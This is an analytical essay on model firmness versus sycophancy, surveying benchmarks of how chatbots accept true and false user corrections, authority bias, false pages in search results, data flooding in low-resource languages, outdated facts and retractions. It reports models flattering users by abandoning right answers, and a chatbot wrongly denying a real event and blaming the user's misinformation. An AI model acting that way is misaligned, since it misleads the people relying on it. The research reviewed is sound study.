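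From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. In an analysis published in August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before the fact check appeared and six after. Most involved fake or wrongly captioned images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window that most of the models identified as real. Every model that had been wrong about the window answered correctly after the fact check came out, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real.

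Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so its list can't be turned into an error rate or compared with NPR's figure of three-quarters. OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary products, and Google added that its current website debunked the same claims. Even so, a single fact check was sometimes enough to change an answer on a new subject, and a single false article might do the same where no fact check exists.

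A false page in the search results can raise the probability of a wrong answer, just as a user's false claim can. Any rule that uses answer probability therefore again needs the probability from before the model read the page. For a recent event, however, that probability will usually, and rightly, be low.

When chatbots first gained web search, they stopped refusing to answer. In NewsGuard's yearly audits, refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that chatbots seemed to treat frequent repetition of a claim as a sign of consensus. The 2026 results suggest that the leading products now judge sources better, although the two tests used different questions.

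### Where flooding is cheap

English has so much text that even large campaigns make up a small part of it, but many other languages have less text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 0.19% of the English pages in a large public training set in 2025. In a companion set for other languages, it supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. These figures include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, but government-controlled outlets supplied nearly 60% of the state media pages in each of those two languages.

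The balance can also shift when reliable text disappears. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent outlets starting to block the programs that collect web pages. If eight of the nine true pages in the bus fare example were lost this way, nine false pages, instead of 81, would be enough to give the false answer a probability of 0.9.

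So a model can most safely hold firm on answers supported by a large body of older text from unconnected sources, preferably in the language of the question. London as the capital of the UK meets that standard, but the dose of a rarely mentioned drug, the details of last night's explosion and a village's history asked about in Uyghur do not, however high the probability. A large volume of text is not enough by itself. In June 2025, The Telegraph and other established outlets reported that Chinese cargo planes had gone to Iran, and the story filled the search results. NewsGuard found chatbots repeating it as fact, although the cargo airline Cargolux said its tracking data showed none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace.

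Comparing a model's answers in different languages may expose some that were planted. When Churina and colleagues asked their retrained models the same questions in Russian, the models gave more unclear answers and less often gave the false version they had learned in English. A developer could also compare a model with its previous version. If a long-settled answer has changed and no new event or discovery explains the change, the new answer needs an outside check before the model defends it.

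## Testing whether correct users and experts are heard

Most tests of firmness only push the model toward wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answer would pass them. Some tests also challenge the model's wrong answers but leave the results out of the score. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, on the grounds that a change from wrong to right isn't clearly an error. That is fair, but keeping a wrong answer when challenged is an error, and the score omits it.

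Adding changes from right to wrong and changes from wrong to right together is no better, because the total counts corrections as faults. Celebi and colleagues describe an earlier test, SycEval, which put sycophancy at about 58% on mathematics and medical questions, but most of those changes went from wrong to right. Low scores are ambiguous as well, since a model could score zero by judging objections well or by ignoring them. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored zero in 22 of 24 small tests of sycophancy.

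### Scoring both kinds of change

Nee and colleagues used a set of 600 four-option questions, SycoBench-600, that covers both errors. If the model's first answer is right, the user suggests a particular wrong option. If it is wrong, the user suggests the right one. The user offers no evidence in either case. The wrong-flip rate $F$ is the share of right answers that the model leaves after a wrong suggestion, and the correct-update rate $U$ is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with the right one after a correct suggestion. Selectivity is the difference,

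$$S = U - F.$$

The figures below are percentages, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong-flip rate | Correct-update rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 8.3 | 79.9 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9 | 47.6 | 99.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 24.9 | 70.5 | 45.6 |
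| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.7 | 9.9 | 43.4 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.1 | 3.9 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 13.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.1 | 49.9 | 35.8 | −14.1 |

Nee and colleagues distinguish four patterns in how models respond when a user suggests an answer. GPT-4o is selective, usually keeping right answers and accepting right corrections. GPT-4o mini is resistant and usually rejects the user's suggestion, right or wrong. SmolLM3 follows every suggestion. Gemma3 is destabilised, giving up right answers more readily than it accepts right corrections. A model can respond differently to other kinds of pressure. GPT-4o mini was far less firm when the user expressed doubt or cited an authority without naming an option. It abandoned about 62% of its right answers under at least one of the three kinds of pressure, but only 3.9% under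 wrong suggestions alone.

A test with only wrong suggestions would rank GPT-4o mini first of the ten models and Claude 3.5 Haiku seventh, yet users with a right correction succeeded about three times as often with Haiku as with GPT-4o mini. Selectivity alone can also mislead, because a model that never changed its answer would score zero, the same as SmolLM3. A fair report therefore needs both the rate at which a model accepts right corrections and the rate at which it accepts wrong suggestions.

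A model can be selective even when the user gives no evidence, probably because the right option is usually more plausible than a randomly chosen wrong one, so the model already gave it a fair amount of probability and needs little pressure to switch to it. If so, selectivity on these questions is weak evidence about the cases that worry critics of likelihood-grounded steadfastness, where the model gives the truth almost no probability.

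Correct-update rates are also hard to measure in good models because they make few mistakes. Gemini's rate of 59.0% is based on only 78 wrong answers, and the 95% interval for its selectivity runs from about 40 to 69 points.

### Newer models

All ten of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models mostly measure related quantities, not these two rates. The closest is an arithmetic test by Huang and Zhang, in which a model follows a small program through many rounds and outputs whether the result passes a threshold. There are only two possible answers, so a user who disagrees is right whenever the model is wrong. The difference between how often the model abandons wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones is therefore close to selectivity.

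Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently and by 65 when the user only expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. Sonnet was selective because it recalculated. It showed written calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected and in 70 to 91% under most of the polite objections, and 85 to 94% of those recalculated replies reached the correct answer. When Haiku replied to the fairly confident opinion without showing calculations, it switched 98% of the time.

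Written calculations can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet a full derivation as its own earlier answer, sometimes with an error planted in one round. When the user disputed a wrong answer, Sonnet was 29 to 41 percentage points less likely to give it up if it came with a flawed derivation than if it was stated alone. Sonnet still corrected 38 to 57% of the flawed derivations and abandoned only 4 to 6% of the sound ones. The experiment covered only 21 problem settings, and some of its results did not replicate on new problems.

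*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026) tested thirteen current models as engineering tutors, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5. Its 200 problems concern trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. A student submits a correct solution but insists that it is wrong because friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all disagree with it. Even on problems they had solved themselves in a separate run, models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the student's correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions, so a model that is good at solving the problems doesn't always defend a student's correct work.

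The student also demands to know where the mistake is, and Apostolakis and colleagues did not test a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency of the models to find fault. When students submitted flawed work and just asked whether it was correct, the models identified the faulty step 90 to 100% of the time.

Five models confirmed correct solutions more often than they solved the problems themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 129 of the 200 problems but confirmed 152 solutions, so it accepted at least 23 solutions to problems it had failed. Following a worked solution is often easier than finding one, so a user who shows the working can correct a model that would have gone wrong alone.

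### Accepting true and false claims alike

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of both errors, covering 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. A true or false claim about the answer, attributed to a user or a document, preceded each question.

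The models accepted a true claim 78 to 90% of the time when they would otherwise have been wrong. They also gave up 59 to 69% of their right answers after seeing a false claim. Li and colleagues call a model impressionable if it accepts at least half of the true claims but resists fewer than half of the false ones. By that definition, 67 to 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the subject and on whether the claim came from a user or a document. The models accepted claims from documents somewhat more often than claims from users, whether the claims were true or false.

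Several features of the test made the models more likely to give way. Many had received no post-training, most had to reply with a single letter, and the claim came before the model had given an answer. The results show that these models were not very good at telling true claims from false ones at a glance, but not how a current chatbot would treat a user who disputes an answer it has worked out.

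Li and colleagues then trained two of the models on examples containing true, false and conflicting claims.

| Model | Wrong-flip rate | Correct-update rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B after | 33% | 65% | 32 points |
| Llama 3 8B before | 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| Llama 3 8B after | 41% | 65% | 24 points |

Both models became more selective, and wrong flips fell much more than correct updates did. But Qwen3 now rejected true claims 35% of the time, up from 8%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many of the claims are true. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that work against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

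Models may be able to resist more false claims without accepting fewer true ones. Li and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, in the mode where it reasons before answering, to rely only on its own knowledge. The share of correct answers it kept when presented with a false claim rose from 45% to 57%, and they report no drop in its acceptance of true claims.

### Right answers that give way before wrong ones

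Some tests find that models give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, challenged ten models on 1,000 biomedical questions with the possible answers yes, no and maybe. The user objected four times, beginning with mild confusion and ending with open distrust of AI. Kim and colleagues summarise the outcome in a Sticky Incorrect Ratio,

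$$\text{SIR} = \frac{\text{share of wrong answers kept through all four objections}}{\text{share of right answers kept through all four objections}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that a model kept a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-5 kept 31.6% of its wrong answers and 11.6% of its right ones, for a ratio of about 2.7. The ratio was as high as 5.1 for GPT-4.1 and between 1.1 and 1.9 for the Gemini models. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio below 1, at 0.7, though it changed most of its right answers and most of its wrong ones.

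Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models are paradoxically more confident in their wrong answers. It could also reflect a tendency the researchers noticed in the models to choose "maybe" and stick to it, since a hedged answer is easy to keep when someone objects. If "maybe" is wrong more often than "yes" or "no", that habit alone would raise the ratio. The prompts after the first answer also included an instruction to be consistent, which discourages models from correcting mistakes as well as from giving in.

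A model that changes its answer may still be wrong. The objections were not designed to supply the right answer, so a model that drops a wrong "yes" may switch to a wrong "maybe". In other tests that supplied no answer, models abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. According to *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model told that it was wrong abandoned 22 to 32% of its right answers but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models abandoned right answers about 42 to 43% of the time and corrected wrong ones 12.5 to 14% of the time.

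Those figures seem to contradict the table from Nee and colleagues, where eight of ten models had positive selectivity. The difference probably comes from what the user says. On SycoBench-600, a correct user names the right option, so the model only has to recognise it. When a user says only "that's wrong", the model has to find the answer itself, on a question it has already got wrong. Users who know the answer should therefore state it, and tests of whether models accept corrections should include the answer in the correction.

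### Claims of rank and signs of education

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the rank of the person making a suggestion. They gave eleven open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added a line saying, without reasons, that someone thought the answer was, say, B. In medicine, that person could be a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The table shows how one small version of DeepSeek-R1 responded on a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, it got 54.3% of them right.

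| Who endorsed an answer | Change in accuracy when the endorsed answer was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's endorsement strongly shifted the model toward either right or wrong answers, while a first-year student's correct answer made it less accurate. Not every model showed this pattern as clearly, but endorsements from higher-ranked people generally had more influence, whether they were right or wrong. Physicians' endorsements could also make the model more confident in wrong answers.

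Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias. Some of it is reasonable, because physicians know more medicine than first-year students, and a model that can't check an answer ought to give physicians' opinions more weight. Following a user who claims to be a physician improves accuracy if physicians are right more than about 48% of the time, according to the figures in the table. Real physicians would surely do better than that on exam questions, but any user can claim to be one.

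The test is weaker evidence about models that reason, because Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters. Even the models built to reason had no chance to work through the question. On the mathematics questions, which have five options, some models scored about as well as guessing. The proposed remedy was to subtract a pattern of internal activity associated with an expert style of writing, which made the models more accurate when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues don't report the effect when the physician endorsed a right answer, and the change could well have made the models ignore those endorsements too.

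Users can affect a model in this way without claiming any rank. Chat models form internal estimates of a user's education from how the person writes, and researchers can read and alter those estimates. One small experiment altered this estimate in Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The conversation contained a correct answer from the model, and the user insisted on a wrong one. The model adopted the wrong answer 62% of the time without any change, 97% when the experimenter raised the estimate, and 39% when the experimenter lowered it. A random change to the model's internal activity made no difference.

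A follow-up tested the reverse case, in which the model was wrong and the user was right. The model nearly always accepted corrections from users it took to be educated, and accepted fewer from those it took to be uneducated. It also wrote less when it took the user to be educated, so it probably wasn't checking those corrections. Deferring to people who seem competent may be sensible for a weak model facing a hard question, but this was arithmetic that the model could have redone.

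Llama 2 is very old, and a modern model may recalculate. If the effect persists on questions of fact, it would be unfair as well as inaccurate, because education is a poor guide to who knows a bus fare. The driver in the earlier example may write in short, misspelled sentences and still be the only person in the conversation who has seen the new price.

### The expert and the impostor

Suppose a chatbot gives the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 20 mg, as GPT-4o did in the experiment with altered documents. A pharmacist replies, "I'm a pharmacist, and it's 30," and a prankster replies, "I'm a pharmacist, and it's 45." GPT-4o accepted both numbers when a document supplied them. If both people wrote only "I'm a pharmacist, and that's wrong", their messages would be identical, and a model using any rule based only on the conversation would yield to both equally often. Making the model firmer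 would therefore make it less likely to accept the pharmacist's correction to the same extent as the prankster's.

To tell them apart, the model needs something that the pharmacist can supply and the prankster can't easily fake. Reasons can do this when the model is able to follow them. In the truss problems, for example, it can check the working regardless of who wrote it. Reasons help less when the dispute is over a bare fact such as a price, since there may be nothing to work out.

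For a bare fact, a source is more useful, provided the model opens it. The climate study found that models gave way to users who invented their evidence, so an unchecked citation is little better evidence than a job title. But if the model can read the manufacturer's current label, the user's identity no longer matters, because the model can see that the figure isn't 45 even if the prankster cites the label.

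A specific prediction can help when no document settles the question. The bus driver might say that the day pass also went up on Monday, from $5 to $7. Suppose this prediction would come true nine times in ten if her claim about the fare were correct, and one time in twenty if it were false. If the model looks up the day pass and finds $7, the check has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. Her unsupported word had a ratio of about 8.5, allowing for impostors. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the fare, their combined ratio is 153. A model that began at 19 to 1 in favour of its own answer would then have only about an 11% chance of being right, compared with 69% after her word alone. These chances are invented, but the check shifts the odds so much for a general reason, which is that a fabricator would have to guess what the model was going to find.

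Some people who are right can offer none of these. On Monday morning, before the company updates its website, the driver has no proof. The model can't verify what she says, but it can say that its information may be out of date and suggest checking the notice on the bus.

The probability a model assigns to its answer can't be used to tell the pharmacist from the prankster. It is the same for both before they object, and after they object it partly reflects how persuasive they were.

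### Does high probability make models reject true corrections?

Critics of the rule predict that models will reject true corrections most often when their wrong answers have high probabilities. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The trend in the altered-document experiment fits the prediction, but the experiment combined true and false passages. *Room to Reconsider* finds that a model's initial confidence partly predicts whether it will abandon a right answer, but doesn't report how often models correct wrong answers at different confidence levels.

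By contrast, *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that higher confidence in the first answer neither predicted worse results after repeated feedback nor correlated with how much the model improved. The paper was considering overconfidence as a possible reason models keep failing to take in feedback, even after several chances to correct themselves. A model may therefore resist correction for reasons that have little to do with its answer probability.

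Another experiment in *Room to Reconsider* comes closest to testing the rule itself. It altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make the model keep its answers after an objection that contained no information. Applied to every question, this cut the loss of right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy stayed the same. The experiment then applied the change only where the first answer was estimated to be right, and some versions also pushed the model toward changing its answer elsewhere.

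This selective firmness raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Knowing exactly which first answers were correct would have raised it by 6.9 points. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the figures were 1.0 and 1.5. The estimates were decent, rating a random correct answer above a random wrong one 81% of the time. But they weren't good enough to reliably limit the firmness to correct answers, at least in small models that had to answer without reasoning.

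Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by recording the probability of each first answer on a set like SycoBench-600, grouping the wrong answers by probability, and comparing the correct-update rates. None of the studies above reports that comparison. If the rate falls steeply as probability rises, models already resist valid corrections more when their wrong answers have high probability, as critics fear, and a rule that adds firmness would make this worse. If the rate stays level, only the rule would create that problem. A rule that requires more evidence to change a high-probability answer will, by design, reject some valid corrections. For example, the correction method based on token probabilities made GPT-4o wrongly keep its own answer four times as often.

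## Facts and guidance that have recently changed

Recent changes are the clearest case against holding firm on high-probability answers. A model was right to give last year's bus fare a high probability until the fare went up, but the first users to hear of the increase will now correctly disagree with the model.

### Old pages and new pages

Suppose 900 pages in the training text name a company's former chief executive as its current one, and 100 name her successor. If the model's probabilities followed page counts, as they roughly do for short factual questions, the old name would have a probability of 0.9. If people then write 50 pages a month with the new name and none with the old one, the page counts will be equal after (900 − 100)/50 = 16 months. The new name would need 8,100 pages to reach a probability of 0.9, which would take more than 13 years.

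Even this assumes that the developer keeps retraining the model. Pages written after the knowledge cutoff don't count, so if only 100 pages use the new name by then, the old name's probability stays at 0.9 however many are written later. If the cutoff falls before the change, the training data has no pages that use the new name.

Real models do better than a page count, probably because text often contains dates and words like "former". *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that four small models gave to successive holders of the same post, such as heads of state, chief executives and head coaches. The models gave the earlier holder a higher probability in 53 to 54% of 8,746 handovers. That is far from nine to one, but still slightly worse than tossing a coin. Some of the handovers date back to 2010, so in many cases the later holder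 may have left too.

Sometimes a model has learned the newer name and still prefers the older one. Hossain and colleagues found that putting a date in front of the question produced the newer name in 61 to 81% of such cases. They selected cases in which a dated question favoured the newer name, so the figure would be lower for handovers in general. Still, adding today's date is easy, and a system that uses answer probabilities could add it before calculating them.

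Models do worse when they have to produce the name themselves. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models without post-training on 18 facts that change regularly, such as who holds a title. The models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff for 4% of prompts and an outdated answer that had once been correct for 81%.

### Allowing for changes since the cutoff

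A model can correct for its age before a user says anything. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer was right at the cutoff, and $c$ the chance that the fact has changed since. If any change makes the old answer wrong, the chance that it is right today is

$$p_{\text{now}} = p\,(1 - c).$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $c = 0.30$, this is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. The odds on the answer drop from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1. In the earlier bus fare example, an ordinary passenger's objection had a likelihood ratio of 4, which left the model's answer with an 83% chance of being right. Starting from odds of 2 to 1, the same objection leaves it with about a 33% chance, so the model should switch.

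The value of $c$ depends on the kind of fact. A fare with a 3% chance of changing each month has about a 30% chance of changing within a year. For the capital of the UK or the boiling point of water, $c$ is close to zero and the discount makes almost no difference. So a model that allows for change can still hold firm on settled facts, which is much of what defenders of the rule want.

The stated cutoff can be a poor starting point for this calculation. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models' knowledge of successive quarters, for use in finance. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Its self-reported knowledge extended to early 2023. If its knowledge of fares ended equally early, an answer given a year after the stated cutoff would rely on information 42 months old. At 3% a month, the 0.95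 would fall to about 0.26.

Some models decline to answer when a question is clearly about something after their training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), the refusal rate on such questions ranged from 13% for a small Gemma 3 model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But someone who asks how much a bus ticket costs doesn't mention a date, so nothing in the question shows that the answer may have changed.

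An answer's probability is almost no help in finding outdated answers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about 1,342 facts, such as who led a government, coached a team or owned a company. They checked whether token probability could separate facts that had changed since training from those that had not. Token probability scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. On average, the models were less certain of outdated answers than of correct ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily, and the models were more certain of 31% of the outdated answers than of the median correct one. A rule that protected the half of the correct answers the models were most certain of would therefore also protect nearly a third of the outdated ones.

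A detector that Elbadry and colleagues trained on the models' internal signals did much better, scoring between 0.83 and 0.95. No model can have read about a change that came after its training, and they think the detector instead picks up competition between possible holders of a post. It might work less well for fares or drug doses, where there is no list of rival names. The result also counts against searching the web only when the model is unsure, a common way to save money. A model is often sure of an outdated answer, so it would skip many of the most necessary searches.

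### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper because of problems found after publication. Copies of the paper, news stories about it and later papers that cite it usually stay online, while the retraction may add only a notice and a few reports. As with other recent changes, outdated pages can outnumber those with the correction, and here the number of outdated pages may keep growing.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The journals had retracted them all at least nine months before the models' cutoffs, but the models still described 82 to 88% of them as not retracted. They often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may not have used whatever they had learned about it. They wrongly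 reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers about other papers.

The models answered "not retracted" for about 85% of the retracted papers and 99.9% of the others, so the answer is very weak evidence that a paper still stands. But retractions are rare, so the answer is nearly always right, and a model that gave it a probability of 0.99 could be well calibrated. A rule based on that probability would require very strong evidence from every user who correctly reported a retraction.

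Developers can't easily delete a retracted claim from a model either. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, collected 141 claims from 91 retracted papers and wrote two sets of differently worded questions about them. They kept only questions that OLMo 3, an open model, reliably answered as the papers did. When they trained the model to forget the answers to the first set, its score fell from 88% to 45% on that set but only from 85% to 78% on the second. Training it to forget the second set carried over better, cutting its score on the first to 55%. Another method made a Llama model forget most of both sets, but the model also lost about 14 points on a test of general knowledge.

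Making a model forget retracted papers may be the wrong goal. A retraction removes support for a claim but doesn't prove it false, and a user who asks about a famous retracted paper needs to know what it claimed and that the journal retracted it.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the operation on social media hours later (Fortune, 2026). That day, an editor at Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the confusion came from sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture and suggested that misinformation was to blame. Marcus writes that Claude and Google did not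 make this mistake.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, but its error probably came from how the product determined when to search. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching the web, and its developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. Searches cost money and slow down replies, so companies use automatic systems to select which questions need one. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing on the answer. The claim apparently got less checking because it looked suspicious, although a search would have settled it.

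Allowing for changes since the cutoff would not have helped much. In 2024, few people would have put the chance of American forces capturing Maduro by January 2026 near 30%. A model relying on memory had good reason to doubt the claim, but no reason to flatly deny it. The same claim, made on 3 January and 5 January, looked like a fabrication when ChatGPT relied on memory and like news when it searched.

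Newer models have the same difficulty when they can't check. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, whether single news passages from after their cutoffs were fabricated. The models said yes to 98% of the fabricated passages, but also to 46% of the genuine ones. A "genuine" verdict from one of these models is therefore much stronger evidence than a "fabricated" one, with a likelihood ratio of about 26 in the passage's favour, compared with only about 2.1 for fabrication.

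When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. Without that hint, they rejected much of the real news as suspicious.

### Outdated search results

Searching helps only if it finds current information. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required courts to defer to government agencies. When given no documents, all twelve models tested scored at or near 100% on medical reversals that long predated their training. On recent ones, GPT-4o got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

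When four open models received an up-to-date document, they followed it in 97 to 100% of trials, which should help anyone who corrects a model and can point to the new guidance. But the models also followed many outdated documents. Without being told to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its right answers after receiving an outdated one, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 right answers about medicine.

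Defenders of the rule can fairly cite these cases as support, because the model's own answer was already up to date and holding firm would have helped. Holding firm would do harm whenever that answer was outdated.

Telling models when the old guidance lapsed did help. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document containing the old guidance, with "today" set either before or after the guidance changed. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model gave the appropriate answer on both dates for all 50 reversals, and the larger Llama model did so for at least 47. So a pharmacist correcting a chatbot should give the new dose and say which guideline replaced the old one and when.

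### Accepting a revision without getting it right

A model can accept that guidance has changed and still give bad advice. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChronoEvo, a dataset of 1,709 revisions to clinical guideline recommendations. In the main test, each of 14 models received the earlier recommendation and supporting evidence from the updated guideline, and had to write the new recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change.

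| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it | Gap between recognising and incorporating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |

Suppose a new guideline extends a drug to people over 65 with healthy kidneys. A model that recommends it to everyone over 65 has included the change but left out an important condition. Two physicians checked 300 of the answers and found 144 incomplete, but they judged only 61 of those clinically wrong.

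ChronoEvo provides little evidence about answer probability, because Zeng and colleagues judged what the models wrote and did not measure how probable the old recommendation had been. If attachment to old, high-probability answers were the main problem, many of the faulty answers should have contained outdated guidance. For Qwen3-4B, only 5.9% of all answers contained it, although 41.5% were incomplete. Most of the faults were other errors, such as leaving out conditions. Even the outdated guidance may have come from the prompt, which included the earlier recommendation. Telling the model to put the new evidence first cut the share of answers with outdated guidance to 4.3%, but didn't clearly increase the share of complete answers.

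This is mildly reassuring about stubbornness, at least when a model has the new guideline in front of it. ChronoEvo doesn't test cases where a user only says that the guidance has changed, which is weaker evidence. It does show why counting accepted corrections can make a model look better than it is. A model that switches to the right option on a multiple-choice test has fully corrected its answer, but in a conversation with a doctor it may agree that the guideline has changed and then get the new details wrong.

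### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the rule can reply that most claims of a sudden reversal are false. People announce deaths, cures and arrests that never happened, and a model that believed them all would be useless. People also fabricate evidence of real events. After Maduro's capture, fact-checkers found that many pictures supposedly showing it were AI-generated or manipulated (EBU Spotlight, *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*; Dirga, 2026, *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*). A user who sent ChatGPT one of these pictures as proof would have been using a fake picture to support a true claim.

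Claims that a fact has changed are probably true far more often in some subjects than in others. Doubt is sensible when a stranger reports that a president has been captured, because such events are rare and people are tempted to make them up. But fares, office-holders, software and treatment guidelines change all the time, and few people have a reason to make up a new bus fare.

The defenders' better argument is that search settles many of these disputes, so a model does little harm by holding firm for the few seconds it takes to check. That is true, and in NPR's tests in July 2026, chatbots with web access handled most recent false stories well. But the search is what protects the user, so a model should decide whether to search based on whether the fact could have changed, however confident it is. If it can't search, it can at least date its answer, as Perplexity did when it said that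 Maduro was president "as of late 2025". That part was accurate, and the reply would have been much less misleading if it had not also suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation.

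## Minority positions, fringe claims and disputed values

A web search can show that a bus fare went up or that a president lost office. It helps less when a user holds a view that few people share, because most of the pages it finds will take the other side. Whether a model should hold firm depends on why the view is rare. "Minority view" can mean four different things, and a model may give all of them the same low probability.

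| Minority view | Example | Effect of holding firm against it |
|---|---|---|
| A true claim that few sources state | A family's account of a flood that no newspaper covered | Keeps a gap or an error in the record |
| A live position in an expert dispute | The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics | Presents an open question as closed |
| A claim that experts have examined and rejected | Vaccines cause autism | Protects people from a known error |
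| A value or tradition that few people share | The Jain practice of not eating root vegetables | Treats a common preference as a correct answer |

### Claims that few sources record

Before ChatGPT was released, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model may present a majority opinion as fact. They expected models to favour the prominent account of a historical event over a correct account that contradicts it. The correct account may be scarce in training text because it was passed on by word of mouth, written in a less common language or censored. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may do more harm than one right half the time, because people will rely on it more.

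This was mostly a prediction. The main evidence was that GPT-3, a 2020 model, tended to answer with common names such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia.

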